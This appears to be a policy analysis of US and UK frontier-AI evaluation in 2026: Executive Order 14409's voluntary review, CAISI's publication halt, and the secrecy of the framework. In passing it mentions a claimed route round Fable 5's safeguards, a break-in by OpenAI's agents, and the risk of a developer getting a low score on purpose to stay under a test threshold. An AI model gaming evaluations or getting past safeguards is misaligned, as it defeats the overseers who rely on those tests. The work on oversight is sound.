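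Taking evidence in the legislature was slow, but it produced an answer. The House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to Bailey on 25 June to ask which part of the system was in charge of the response for financial services. In his reply on 9 July, Bailey described cyber resilience as "inherently a shared responsibility" and added in a footnote that the Treasury was the lead department. Without the committee's question, the public might not have learned how loosely the government had divided responsibility. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that members then questioned him on 14 July.

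The best-known international synthesis is the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments. Its second edition came out in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. The writers publish shorter updates between editions, but even those suit slow questions better than a new model. A government without its own testers can use a synthesis to learn which results several teams have confirmed, but a bank that must act within days needs advice from elsewhere.

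None of these routes requires the recipient of a finding to say publicly what they will do about it. American transport law offers a model. It requires the transport secretary to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. A similar rule could require a named minister or regulator to answer any serious finding from an evaluation body, even if only to say that they will do nothing.

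### What makes a finding usable

David Cash and colleagues argued in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) that scientific advice is more likely to influence decisions when the people concerned find it credible, relevant to a choice they face, and fairly produced. UK AISI's report did well on credibility, since the testers had no model to sell and stated the limits of their work. It did less well on relevance, because no choice depended on whether Mythos Preview finished the simulation in three of its attempts or in none.

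Stating uncertainty in numbers would have helped with the confusion over "substantially" and "incrementally". Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to interpret phrases such as "very likely" from reports by the UN's climate panel. Readers' estimates were much less extreme than the panel intended, even when they were given its definitions, and printing the numbers beside the words helped. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, although officials sometimes fear that admitting doubt will lose them the public's trust. Ministers could therefore have written "three of ten attempts, on a network with no defenders" with little loss of trust.

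People who receive a warning tend to wait for a clearer one, and agreeing on a threshold beforehand also helps with this. Chatham House's *Managing Famine Risk* (2013) describes how forecasters warned of the 2011 Somali famine months in advance, but most donors waited until the United Nations had declared it. Some aid agencies now agree on a threshold in advance and release money automatically when a forecast exceeds it.

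An AI version might commit the Bank of England to bringing forward a stress test once a model beats a simulated network with active defenders. If the threshold were at least three successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would trigger it about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 40 per cent would fail to trigger it about one time in six. More attempts would reduce both errors. A fixed threshold could also go out of date, as the tests do, so the authorities would have to revise it whenever the testers built a harder simulation.

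A finding is also more useful when it informs someone's decision. Black described the size of the change in capability rather badly, yet her letter was probably the most usable of the spring's warnings, because it told specific companies to carry out a specific duty and expect a call. The AI Security Institute published something almost as usable in July, when it estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. A bank could work out from this that, if the gap held, anyone might be able to download a model as capable as Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The institute warned that the gap might not hold after such a large jump, but even an uncertain date helps a security manager schedule engineers more than a vague description of the change does.

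## The US dispute over review before release, May–June 2026

By early May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Trump administration was considering preclearance (government approval before release) for new models, according to reports relayed by Axios. But the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June only invited developers to give the government an early look at some models, for up to 30 days.

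Officials had discussed stronger versions of the executive order. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, citing unnamed sources, that one draft required developers to give officials early access. Some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like drug approval. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly responded that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

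Agencies also disagreed about who should run the tests. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted to lead the testing themselves, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Under the late-May draft, the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security would lead the work and would have to consult several bodies, including NIST, Commerce's measurement laboratory.

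### The cancelled signing

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony for an executive order on AI on the afternoon of 21 May. It called the ceremony off about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). The draft order gave the government up to 90 days with a model. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that some companies wanted 14 days. Trump told reporters he thought the order "could've been a blocker" and he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

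David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, did the most to change Trump's mind. When officials briefed him earlier that week, Sacks said he would accept the order, though he wanted a shorter window. He then called Trump to object. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* cites a Washington Post report that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models, also called. These accounts rely mainly on unnamed officials. Politico also reported that the most senior chief executives could not attend, but Trump's own explanation is more consistent with the phone calls.

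The industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they supported the voluntary system. Less than three weeks earlier, Musk's xAI had agreed to let CAISI test its models, so he presumably did not oppose government testing itself.

Trump's supporters were divided too. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed a letter that week asking Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 87 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and few people would object to blocking a model already described as a threat. The poll is much weaker evidence that voters would accept a month's delay for a model that turned out to be harmless.

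### What changed in twelve days

Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. Apart from minor wording changes, the signed text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) differs from the draft in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* in two ways. It cuts the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. It also requires agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, whereas the draft named only the director.

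In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbyist Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the order "practically the same document". He considered the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry, which still faced most of what it had complained about.

Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) relays a source's claim to Axios that Sacks helped secure the shorter window, the voluntary framework and the language against mandatory licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and contained the licensing clause word for word, so the calls on 20 and 21 May can explain only the shorter window. Sacks may have won the other two points in an earlier round of drafting.

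### What section 3 says

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a testing process and a voluntary framework for using it. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, jointly lead the work. The order does not mention CAISI.

The agencies use a classified testing process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order says that the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, which could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model crosses it, or both. BGR takes this to give the director the final decision. The process covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing a pathogen but mediocre at breaking into networks.

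The framework lets a developer do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
3. Work with the government to choose trusted partners, which receive the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

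The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although many press reports described them as a wait before public release. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 September, a trusted partner such as a bank might get it on 1 October and the public later. The order sets no length for the partners' access and no minimum for the government's, so a developer that gave the government a single weekend would still be within the framework.

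Clause 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as their authority for blocking a release, but section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt pressured to take part could not rely on the word "voluntary" to sue.

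The order doesn't specify what should happen if the testers find that a model is dangerous. Mitchell had reported before the cancelled ceremony that the drafters were putting off that question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies have to carry out the order with existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for its part.

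### Review as a head start for defenders

Supporters of the order argued that review could make it easier to release powerful models. A model that is good at hacking can help both attackers and defenders find flaws in a hospital's software. If the hospital's suppliers get the model first, they can repair those flaws before criminals or a foreign government exploit them. The developer can then release the model with less risk of such attacks.

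Section 2 of the order supports this plan. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies can check reported flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the repairs.

Frazier and Rozenshtein also argue that a credible review might speed up adoption, because large companies may hesitate to use the newest models if they cannot tell whether doing so exposes them to serious risks. They expect a government without an agreed process to overreact after the first major AI-enabled attack. They acknowledge that a developer that takes part releases its models later than one that doesn't, and that officials who help choose partners can favour some companies and leave others less prepared. They think the security benefits outweigh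 these drawbacks.

The argument about defenders is the stronger of the two. Anthropic had already shown with Project Glasswing that a developer can run such a programme itself, and on 2 June it said it had added another 150 organisations. But a government can reach small utilities that no developer would think to contact. It is less clear whether 30 days is enough, because checking and repairing the flaws that Mythos Preview found had been much slower than finding them.

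Review helps buyers less if the results are classified. A bank that can't see the results can't safely assume that the testers found nothing terrible in a released model, because the order lets the developer release it whatever the testers find.

### Review with the power to stop a release

Under the voluntary scheme, the developer of a dangerous model may have the least reason to submit it for review. A developer that does submit a model still decides how to respond to a bad result, and its own launch is at stake. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the scheme could miss a danger: major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short.

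Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for binding review in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 10 June. He welcomed the order as a small step but wanted testing to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects, would test every model above a computing-power threshold. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable.

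Amodei said he had not asked for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. A strict law, he argued, could have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic instead supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures. He thinks Mythos Preview showed that the dangers had become real enough to justify binding rules.

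Anthropic can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small competitor can, although a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small developers. The proposal would also apply to Anthropic's own models, which were among the most capable at hacking.

Preventing abuse of this power is difficult. Amodei would limit the power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days after he published the essay, his company, Anthropic, announced that it had received an order made without such protections. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic said on 12 June that the Commerce Department had used export controls to order it to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company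 complied by switching both models off for every customer.

According to Anthropic, the government believed it had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the weakness was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risk. CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, but its results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

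The government could stop a model ten days after signing an order that disclaimed preclearance, and it did so without a published standard of evidence or a required test. The episode is a good argument for defining the power in law, because officials were already using a cruder version of it. But it also gives opponents reason to doubt that any government would keep to the limits Amodei describes.

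### The warning that review would not stay voluntary

Sacks and the executives who called Trump argued that companies would feel they had to seek clearance whatever the order said, for fear of the consequences of going ahead without it. Sacks also worried that the process would delay minor updates, that the delays would help China, and that a future administration would use the process more aggressively.

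White House officials replied that the draft did not cover minor updates and that the order would not bind a future administration anyway. The second point was true, but the order would still make it much easier for a later government to introduce compulsory review, because that government would inherit a working test, trained staff and an industry used to waiting.

Some evidence of the pressure Sacks had predicted soon appeared. The law firm Skadden advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. The advice was sensible, but if every developer follows it, a company that refuses access will stand out.

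The NSA's discretion worried even some supporters of the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but warned that the government could "weaponize" the designation against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

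A practical objection came from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six were covered and each review took 90 days, testers would be reviewing about six models at any time, compared with about two if each review took 30 days. The shorter window may therefore have been an improvement for a small testing staff.

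The government did interfere with releases in May and June, as some had feared, but these events don't show that the voluntary framework caused the interference. According to press reports, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos before Trump had signed anything. The export-control order came seven weeks before the framework was due. Transformer reported that officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer before approving it. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an order the government would get access through back channels, on terms it set case by case, but the signed order didn't prevent this either.

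### Why some developers wanted a stronger CAISI

The day after the signing, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed making CAISI the main federal body for the safety of advanced models. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but would not approve or block them, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the same position to Congress. He asked for more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more scientists who understood hacking, biological weapons and national security. He also asked members to reject any requirement for approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

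OpenAI had at least two reasons to prefer CAISI. CAISI is a civilian scientific body, whereas the executive order put an intelligence agency in charge, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) notes. OpenAI had also worked with CAISI and its predecessor since 2024, so it knew the testers and their methods.

A strong federal tester would also help OpenAI argue against separate state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the company wanted Congress to adopt the main features of laws in California, New York and Illinois and then prevent states from adding their own rules. OpenAI argued in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state could fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. That is probably true of testing,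 but states can require companies to report accidents or protect whistleblowers without testing anything.

A developer also benefits commercially from a government tester that has no veto. It learns about its model's faults and can tell customers that the government has examined the model, while keeping control of the launch date. The proposal may still have merit, because better testing would be useful whoever makes the final decision.

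CAISI was in a poor position to take on a bigger job. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. A loan from a government technology fund had raised its 2026 funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer, but UK AISI still had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI reported vulnerabilities that the companies left out.

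In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI would eventually need about $100 million. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it needed more resources, partly to attract experts for short periods in government, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill would also commission a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. It would not require developers or cabinet secretaries to act on CAISI's findings.

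### When a review is worth the delay

The disagreement about delay is partly about numbers that nobody has measured. A simple calculation can show which of them matter most. Review before release pays if

p · d · a · L > c · T + (1 − p) · f · a · B

The left side is the expected benefit. It multiplies the chance that the model has a serious fault (*p*), the chance that testers detect it (*d*), the chance that somebody acts on the finding (*a*) and the harm this avoids (*L*). The right side is the expected cost. The review adds *T* days of delay, each costing *c*. If the model has no serious fault, testers raise a false alarm with probability *f*, and if somebody acts on the alarm, the needless hold costs *B*.

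Suppose *p* = 0.05, *d* = 0.6, *a* = 0.5, *L* = 10,000, *c* = 2, *T* = 30, *f* = 0.1 and *B* = 400. These numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars. The benefit is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 150. The delay costs 60 and false alarms cost 19, so the benefit of review exceeds its total cost of 79. The table changes one or two numbers at a time.

| Case | Benefit | Cost | Does review pay? |
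|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 150 | 79 | Yes |
| Findings rarely lead to action (*a* = 0.1) | 30 | 64 | No |
| Testers miss most faults (*d* = 0.2) | 50 | 79 | No |
| Review adds 90 days, with no better detection | 150 | 199 | No |
| Review adds 14 days, with slightly worse detection (*d* = 0.5) | 125 | 47 | Yes |

The second row describes a tester that powerful people ignore. With the other numbers unchanged, the review's cost exceeds its benefit once the chance of action, *a*, falls below about 23 per cent. If *a* is 0.1, even testers who never miss a fault produce a benefit of only 50, against a cost of 64. If every finding leads to action, testers who miss four faults in five still produce a benefit of 100, against a cost of 98. Altman's request for money and scientists would mainly raise *d*, while Amodei's proposed power to block releases would mainly raise *a*.

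The last two rows bear on the argument over whether a review should last 14, 30 or 90 days. With these numbers, a 90-day review would be worse than a 30-day one even if the extra time let testers find every fault. A 14-day review would be better than a 30-day one as long as testers could still find about 47 per cent of faults. The right length therefore depends on how quickly detection improves with time, which testers could measure by recording how far into each review they found each fault. *T* should include only the days that review adds before release. If the government tests a model while its developer is still preparing the launch, a 30-day review may delay release by a week or not at all.

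A larger *L* would change most of these answers. If the harm were ten times as great, review would be worthwhile in every row, including the one where findings rarely lead to action. So people who expect catastrophe and people who expect ordinary software bugs can disagree about review even if they agree on how good the testers are.

The calculation leaves out the cost of testing, the risk that someone steals the model or the results from the government, and the confidence that buyers might gain. It also leaves out the faults that developers may fix beforehand because they expect a review. And it treats the numbers as independent, although a careless developer might be more likely to have a faulty model and less likely to act on a warning.

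Most importantly, the calculation omits the value of early warning when the release goes ahead unchanged. In the second row, there is a 2.7 per cent chance (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9) that testers find a serious fault and nobody changes the release. Defenders could still use the warning to repair their own systems, if they received it in time. If this prevented about an eighth of the harm, or 1,250 units, it would add about 34 units to the benefit, enough for the review to break even.

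## The halt to public US reports and the unpublished framework, June–November 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order inviting developers to show the government their best hacking models, The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The article also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed sources told the Journal that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those officials and that the halt would last while agencies carried out Trump's order.

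### What happened, and who says so

A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross in the article but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer in July that it was still testing models.

The Journal's sources also said the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In early June, NIST's list of the centre's news had no entry for the agreements of 5 May, and its newest item was the DeepSeek report of 1 May. The missing entry is consistent with a removal but doesn't show who would have ordered it.

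CAISI continued to publish some work during the halt. On 17 July it released a 21-page assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and six days later it published a joint report with UK AISI on another Chinese model, Kimi K3. After its second renaming, as CAISSI, it issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and in late November it invited public comment on draft guidance for measuring uplift. So the halt mainly affected test results for American models, and CAISI had published few of those. On NIST's June list, only the two joint reports from 2024 each covered a single American model.

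Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models had also dropped findings on propaganda and censorship (Khanna (2026)). Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish such findings "as appropriate".

The centre lost two directors in four months. The White House forced out Collin Burns in April after four days in the post, and some officials blamed its feud with his former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said the department had always understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Khanna's letter describes Fall's departure as both a resignation and an ousting, but only the resignation is on the record. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent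 director within weeks, but the post was still vacant according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November.

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The tests and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not, but officials would not publish it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House official who confirmed the framework's completion to reporters gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

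Members of Congress from both parties questioned the administration. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd, a Republican, released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", though the Associated Press dated the first questions to August. On 3 August five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) sent nine questions about how the government restricts access to models and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Two days later Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the Treasury about oversight of unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). In his letter of 13 August, Khanna asked Commerce to justify the directors' departures, the deleted announcement and the halt to reports.

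Twenty-eight organisations urged Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to Public Citizen, which campaigns for tighter regulation of business. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, 2026), they accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but argued that the government had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

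The report of 8 November also cited two unnamed former officials as saying that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. It did not identify the office. The account is more credible because CNA had reported on 12 October that officials from the agency would move to the White House. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

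### Five kinds of secrecy

Critics often called the whole system secret, but some parts of it have much better reasons for secrecy than others.

| What outsiders could not see | Position in autumn 2026 | Main reasons for secrecy | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules | Unclassified, but shown only to selected companies | Freedom to revise them | Other developers, legislators |
| The threshold and tests | Classified | Misuse, test leakage, offensive cyber value | Researchers, allies |
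| The results | Reports on American models halted | Misuse, trade secrets, offensive cyber value | Buyers, researchers, the public |
| Participants and trusted partners | No public criteria for choosing partners | Trade secrets, risk of attack | Organisations left out, allies |
| The reporting line | Informal, described by unnamed former officials | Candid advice | Legislators, the public |

#### The rules

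The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules themselves. Officials classify information when its release could damage national security, so the White House more or less conceded that publishing the framework would be safe when it left it unclassified. Trade secrets are no reason to withhold the rules either, because the government wrote them. Officials may want to revise the rules without embarrassment, but NIST regularly publishes drafts and then changes them.

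A developer that has read the rules can plan its launch around a review and prepare the version that testers will want, while its competitors have to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the August previews. The harm may be limited, since Semafor also relayed a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the top American models and exempt cheaper ones. But a small company cannot confirm that it is exempt without seeing the framework. Open-weight developers also risk releasing a model permanently if they share its files early, even with trusted partners.

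The lack of a published standard also hurts customers. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the two sides then negotiated in private for 18 days. Selected partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Customers had no such standard from which to estimate how long the shutdown would last.

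The senators feared that companies and allied governments would respond by adopting Chinese models, but their evidence was weak. They noted that the share price of an unnamed Chinese developer had roughly doubled after the shutdown. If the company was Z.ai, the rise may have come from its release of GLM-5.2 four days after the shutdown began. They also pointed out that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because American models refused to help. That shows that strict safeguards can drive customers away, but not that secret government rules had made the safeguards strict.

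The White House could publish the whole framework except for classified material, which could go in an annex. The senators' questions would make a good outline. They cover the standards for restricting a model, the legal powers, the responsible officials, a company's right to appeal and the criteria for lifting a restriction. They also ask how the government records changes that officials demand informally. An official who suggests a change by phone, with export controls as an implied threat, may leave no record for a court or Congress to examine.

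Tech Policy Press makes a similar comparison with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where outsiders can check the government's work through some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares AI with banking, where outside auditors know what counts as a violation. The banking comparison is particularly useful because American regulators publish their rules but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

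#### The threshold and tests

The reasons for secrecy are much stronger here. A realistic hacking test may contain a working attack, and a published test soon ends up in training data. The choice of targets could reveal which systems the government worries about or wants to break into. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could tune a model to score just below it.

Secrecy protects the threshold less well than the test questions, because a company that asked officials whether each of five successive versions of a model was covered would learn roughly where the threshold was. A developer that officials rarely or never consult would not learn this.

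The government could publish the types and number of tasks, the computing budget, the margin of error and examples it no longer uses. It could also use a public test as a rough guide. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

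Suppose officials announced that a developer need not submit a model scoring below 25 per cent. With 41 tasks, the margin of error could reach 13 points either way, so the cut-off would have to be well below the real threshold. If a model had seen the answers in training, its score would be too high, which would lead to an unnecessary review instead of a missed danger. A developer could still get a low score on purpose by testing its model badly, so the government would have to specify the tools and number of attempts.

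#### The results

Publishing test results can be dangerous while the flaws they reveal remain unfixed. An intelligence agency may also want to exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it. Developers have their own reasons to keep results private, and the order provides for nondisclosure requirements, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes.

These are good reasons for delaying publication and removing details, but they don't justify withholding every result. In the joint report on Kimi K3, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, which the report did not name. Leaving out the names protected very little, because UK AISI had published results for named American models on the same simulation that spring. If a British partner publishes such results, American buyers lose little except their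 own government's opinion, but they would lose much more if Britain stopped publishing.

Without public reports, researchers lose a way to check their own tests. Budd argued that published findings help independent testers and companies improve their methods, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid the unsafe ones. The same reasoning applies to American models, which far more American businesses use.

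CAISSI could publish a short summary a month after each release or once the developer had fixed the flaws, whichever came later. The summary could use the checklist for reading test results as its template. Publication should also have a final deadline, so that a developer could not prevent it by leaving a flaw unfixed. After that deadline, officials could still withhold the details of an attack while disclosing that testers had found one.

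The halt was supposed to be temporary. If it was meant to last only until officials had implemented the order, August was a natural time to reconsider it, since they finished the framework then. The November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research suggests that they either kept the halt or lifted it with little effect.

#### Participants and trusted partners

A developer may not want competitors to know that its new model is almost ready. A trusted partner also has reason to stay anonymous, because criminals would like to steal an unreleased model and might guess that the partner's software has unpatched flaws.

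However, officials who choose one bank for early access give it an advantage over its competitors. Foreign hospitals and power companies may run the same software as American ones, but without public criteria they cannot tell whether they are eligible. The government could publish the criteria and the number of partners in each industry without naming anyone. It could name participating developers after launch, when the model's existence is no longer secret.

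#### The reporting line

Officials need some privacy to give candid advice, so CAISSI should not have to publish every memo it sends to the White House. But disclosing which official supervises the testers would not help a hacker, and keeping it secret mainly makes it harder for a congressional committee to know whom to question when a finding is dropped.

An informal reporting line makes it harder to hold anyone responsible than an official one does. Officially, the centre answers through NIST to the commerce secretary. If its instructions actually come from the White House, both the secretary and the White House can disclaim responsibility for them. It would help to publish the name of the responsible official, set a written rule on who may see findings before publication, and require a record of any changes those people make.

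### Would outside assessors help?

In October the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, criticised the order for letting the NSA director both set the standards and decide which models meet them. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that if one authority does both jobs, no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes.

The director has less control over the standards than this suggests, because the NSA shares responsibility for them with the Treasury and CISA. According to IAPS, a think tank, the three agencies must also consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and Commerce, through NIST. But all of these officials work for the same president, and the order lets none of them overrule the director. Liu is still right on the main point, that nobody outside the government checks the result.

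Her first remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres. These are usually non-profit laboratories or institutes that work mainly for a government sponsor and can hold secret information. She suggests centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services that outside assessors have examined.

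Liu concedes that assessors would add time and expense but thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Those staff are presumably busy with other work, though. Ten extra specialists at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, two-fifths of CAISSI's regular budget, and agencies are supposed to carry out the order with existing funds. The Defense Department could afford that, but it would be a serious burden for a small civilian agency.

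The assessors would not delay any release if they examined the tests and the threshold before the NSA used them. They could then examine them again whenever the agencies made a major change. Repeating every test after the NSA had finished, by contrast, could use up much of the 30 days allowed for a review.

Checking a sample of decisions would be a weak substitute. Suppose the agencies review 24 models a year and misjudge one in ten. Assessors who rechecked six at random would have only a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of finding at least one mistake, assuming they recognised every mistake they checked. They would do better to recheck models that scored near the threshold and cases where the developer disagreed.

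The hardest problem is the centres' dependence on government. The centres don't rely on money from AI developers, because their agreements restrict outside work, and this is an advantage over many private testers. But the Defense Department would choose the assessors, and the NSA is part of that department. A centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. The centres' existing relationships with these agencies, which Liu cites as a strength, make the work easier to start but also make the centres less independent.

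The pool of experts is also small. Chris Fall spent three years as a vice-president at MITRE before joining the Commerce Department, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon built ExploitBench. Neither connection is improper, but assessors should not have to judge a former colleague's decisions or their own university's test.

A sponsor outside the Defense Department would reduce the conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' earlier paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposed a new research centre for the Commerce Department that could recruit from the same pool as industry. The centre would depend less on the NSA, but it would take time to build, and Commerce answers to the same White House. The assessors could also send their report directly to the congressional intelligence committees and publish an unclassified page on whether they found the test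 sound. Without that page, this remedy might improve the secret test but leave the public no better informed.

As a second remedy, Liu proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. An invented example is "maintains software that most American hospitals use". Writing the criteria would take few resources, and NIST could do it while the first reviews were under way. Publishing them would also make favouritism easier to spot.

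Criteria alone would not determine who gets a model, because far more organisations might qualify than could safely receive it. If each partner had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control of its access during the early period, the chance of at least one failure would be 18 per cent with 20 partners and 78 per cent with 150. So NIST would also have to say how officials choose among eligible organisations, and give unsuccessful applicants a reason.

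Published criteria should be the first of the two remedies. They cost very little, cause almost no delay and would help even if the government never hired an outside assessor. Their weakness is that NIST could publish them only if the White House did not object, and the White House had kept an unclassified framework private.

### Is there anything to disclose yet?

The Semafor columnist who compared AI with early aviation thought the critics were overestimating what the government was hiding. He argued that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", because nobody has a mature test that can certify a model as safe, and private laboratories know more about safety than the government does. The framework mainly gives officials a head start on new abilities, including ones the state might want to use in its own cyber operations.

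He is right that no test can show a model to be safe, and publishing a crude threshold could do some harm. A developer might tell customers that its model had "passed" when testers had found only that its hacking ability fell below a certain standard. But the government already uses a threshold to decide which models it wants to see first. Outside criticism is also most useful while a test is immature, and clearly labelling the threshold a "draft" would limit its false authority. His argument does little to justify secrecy about the rules, since they contain no offensive cyber secrets and could be published before the test is mature.

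### Closeness to the White House

Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the AI industry.

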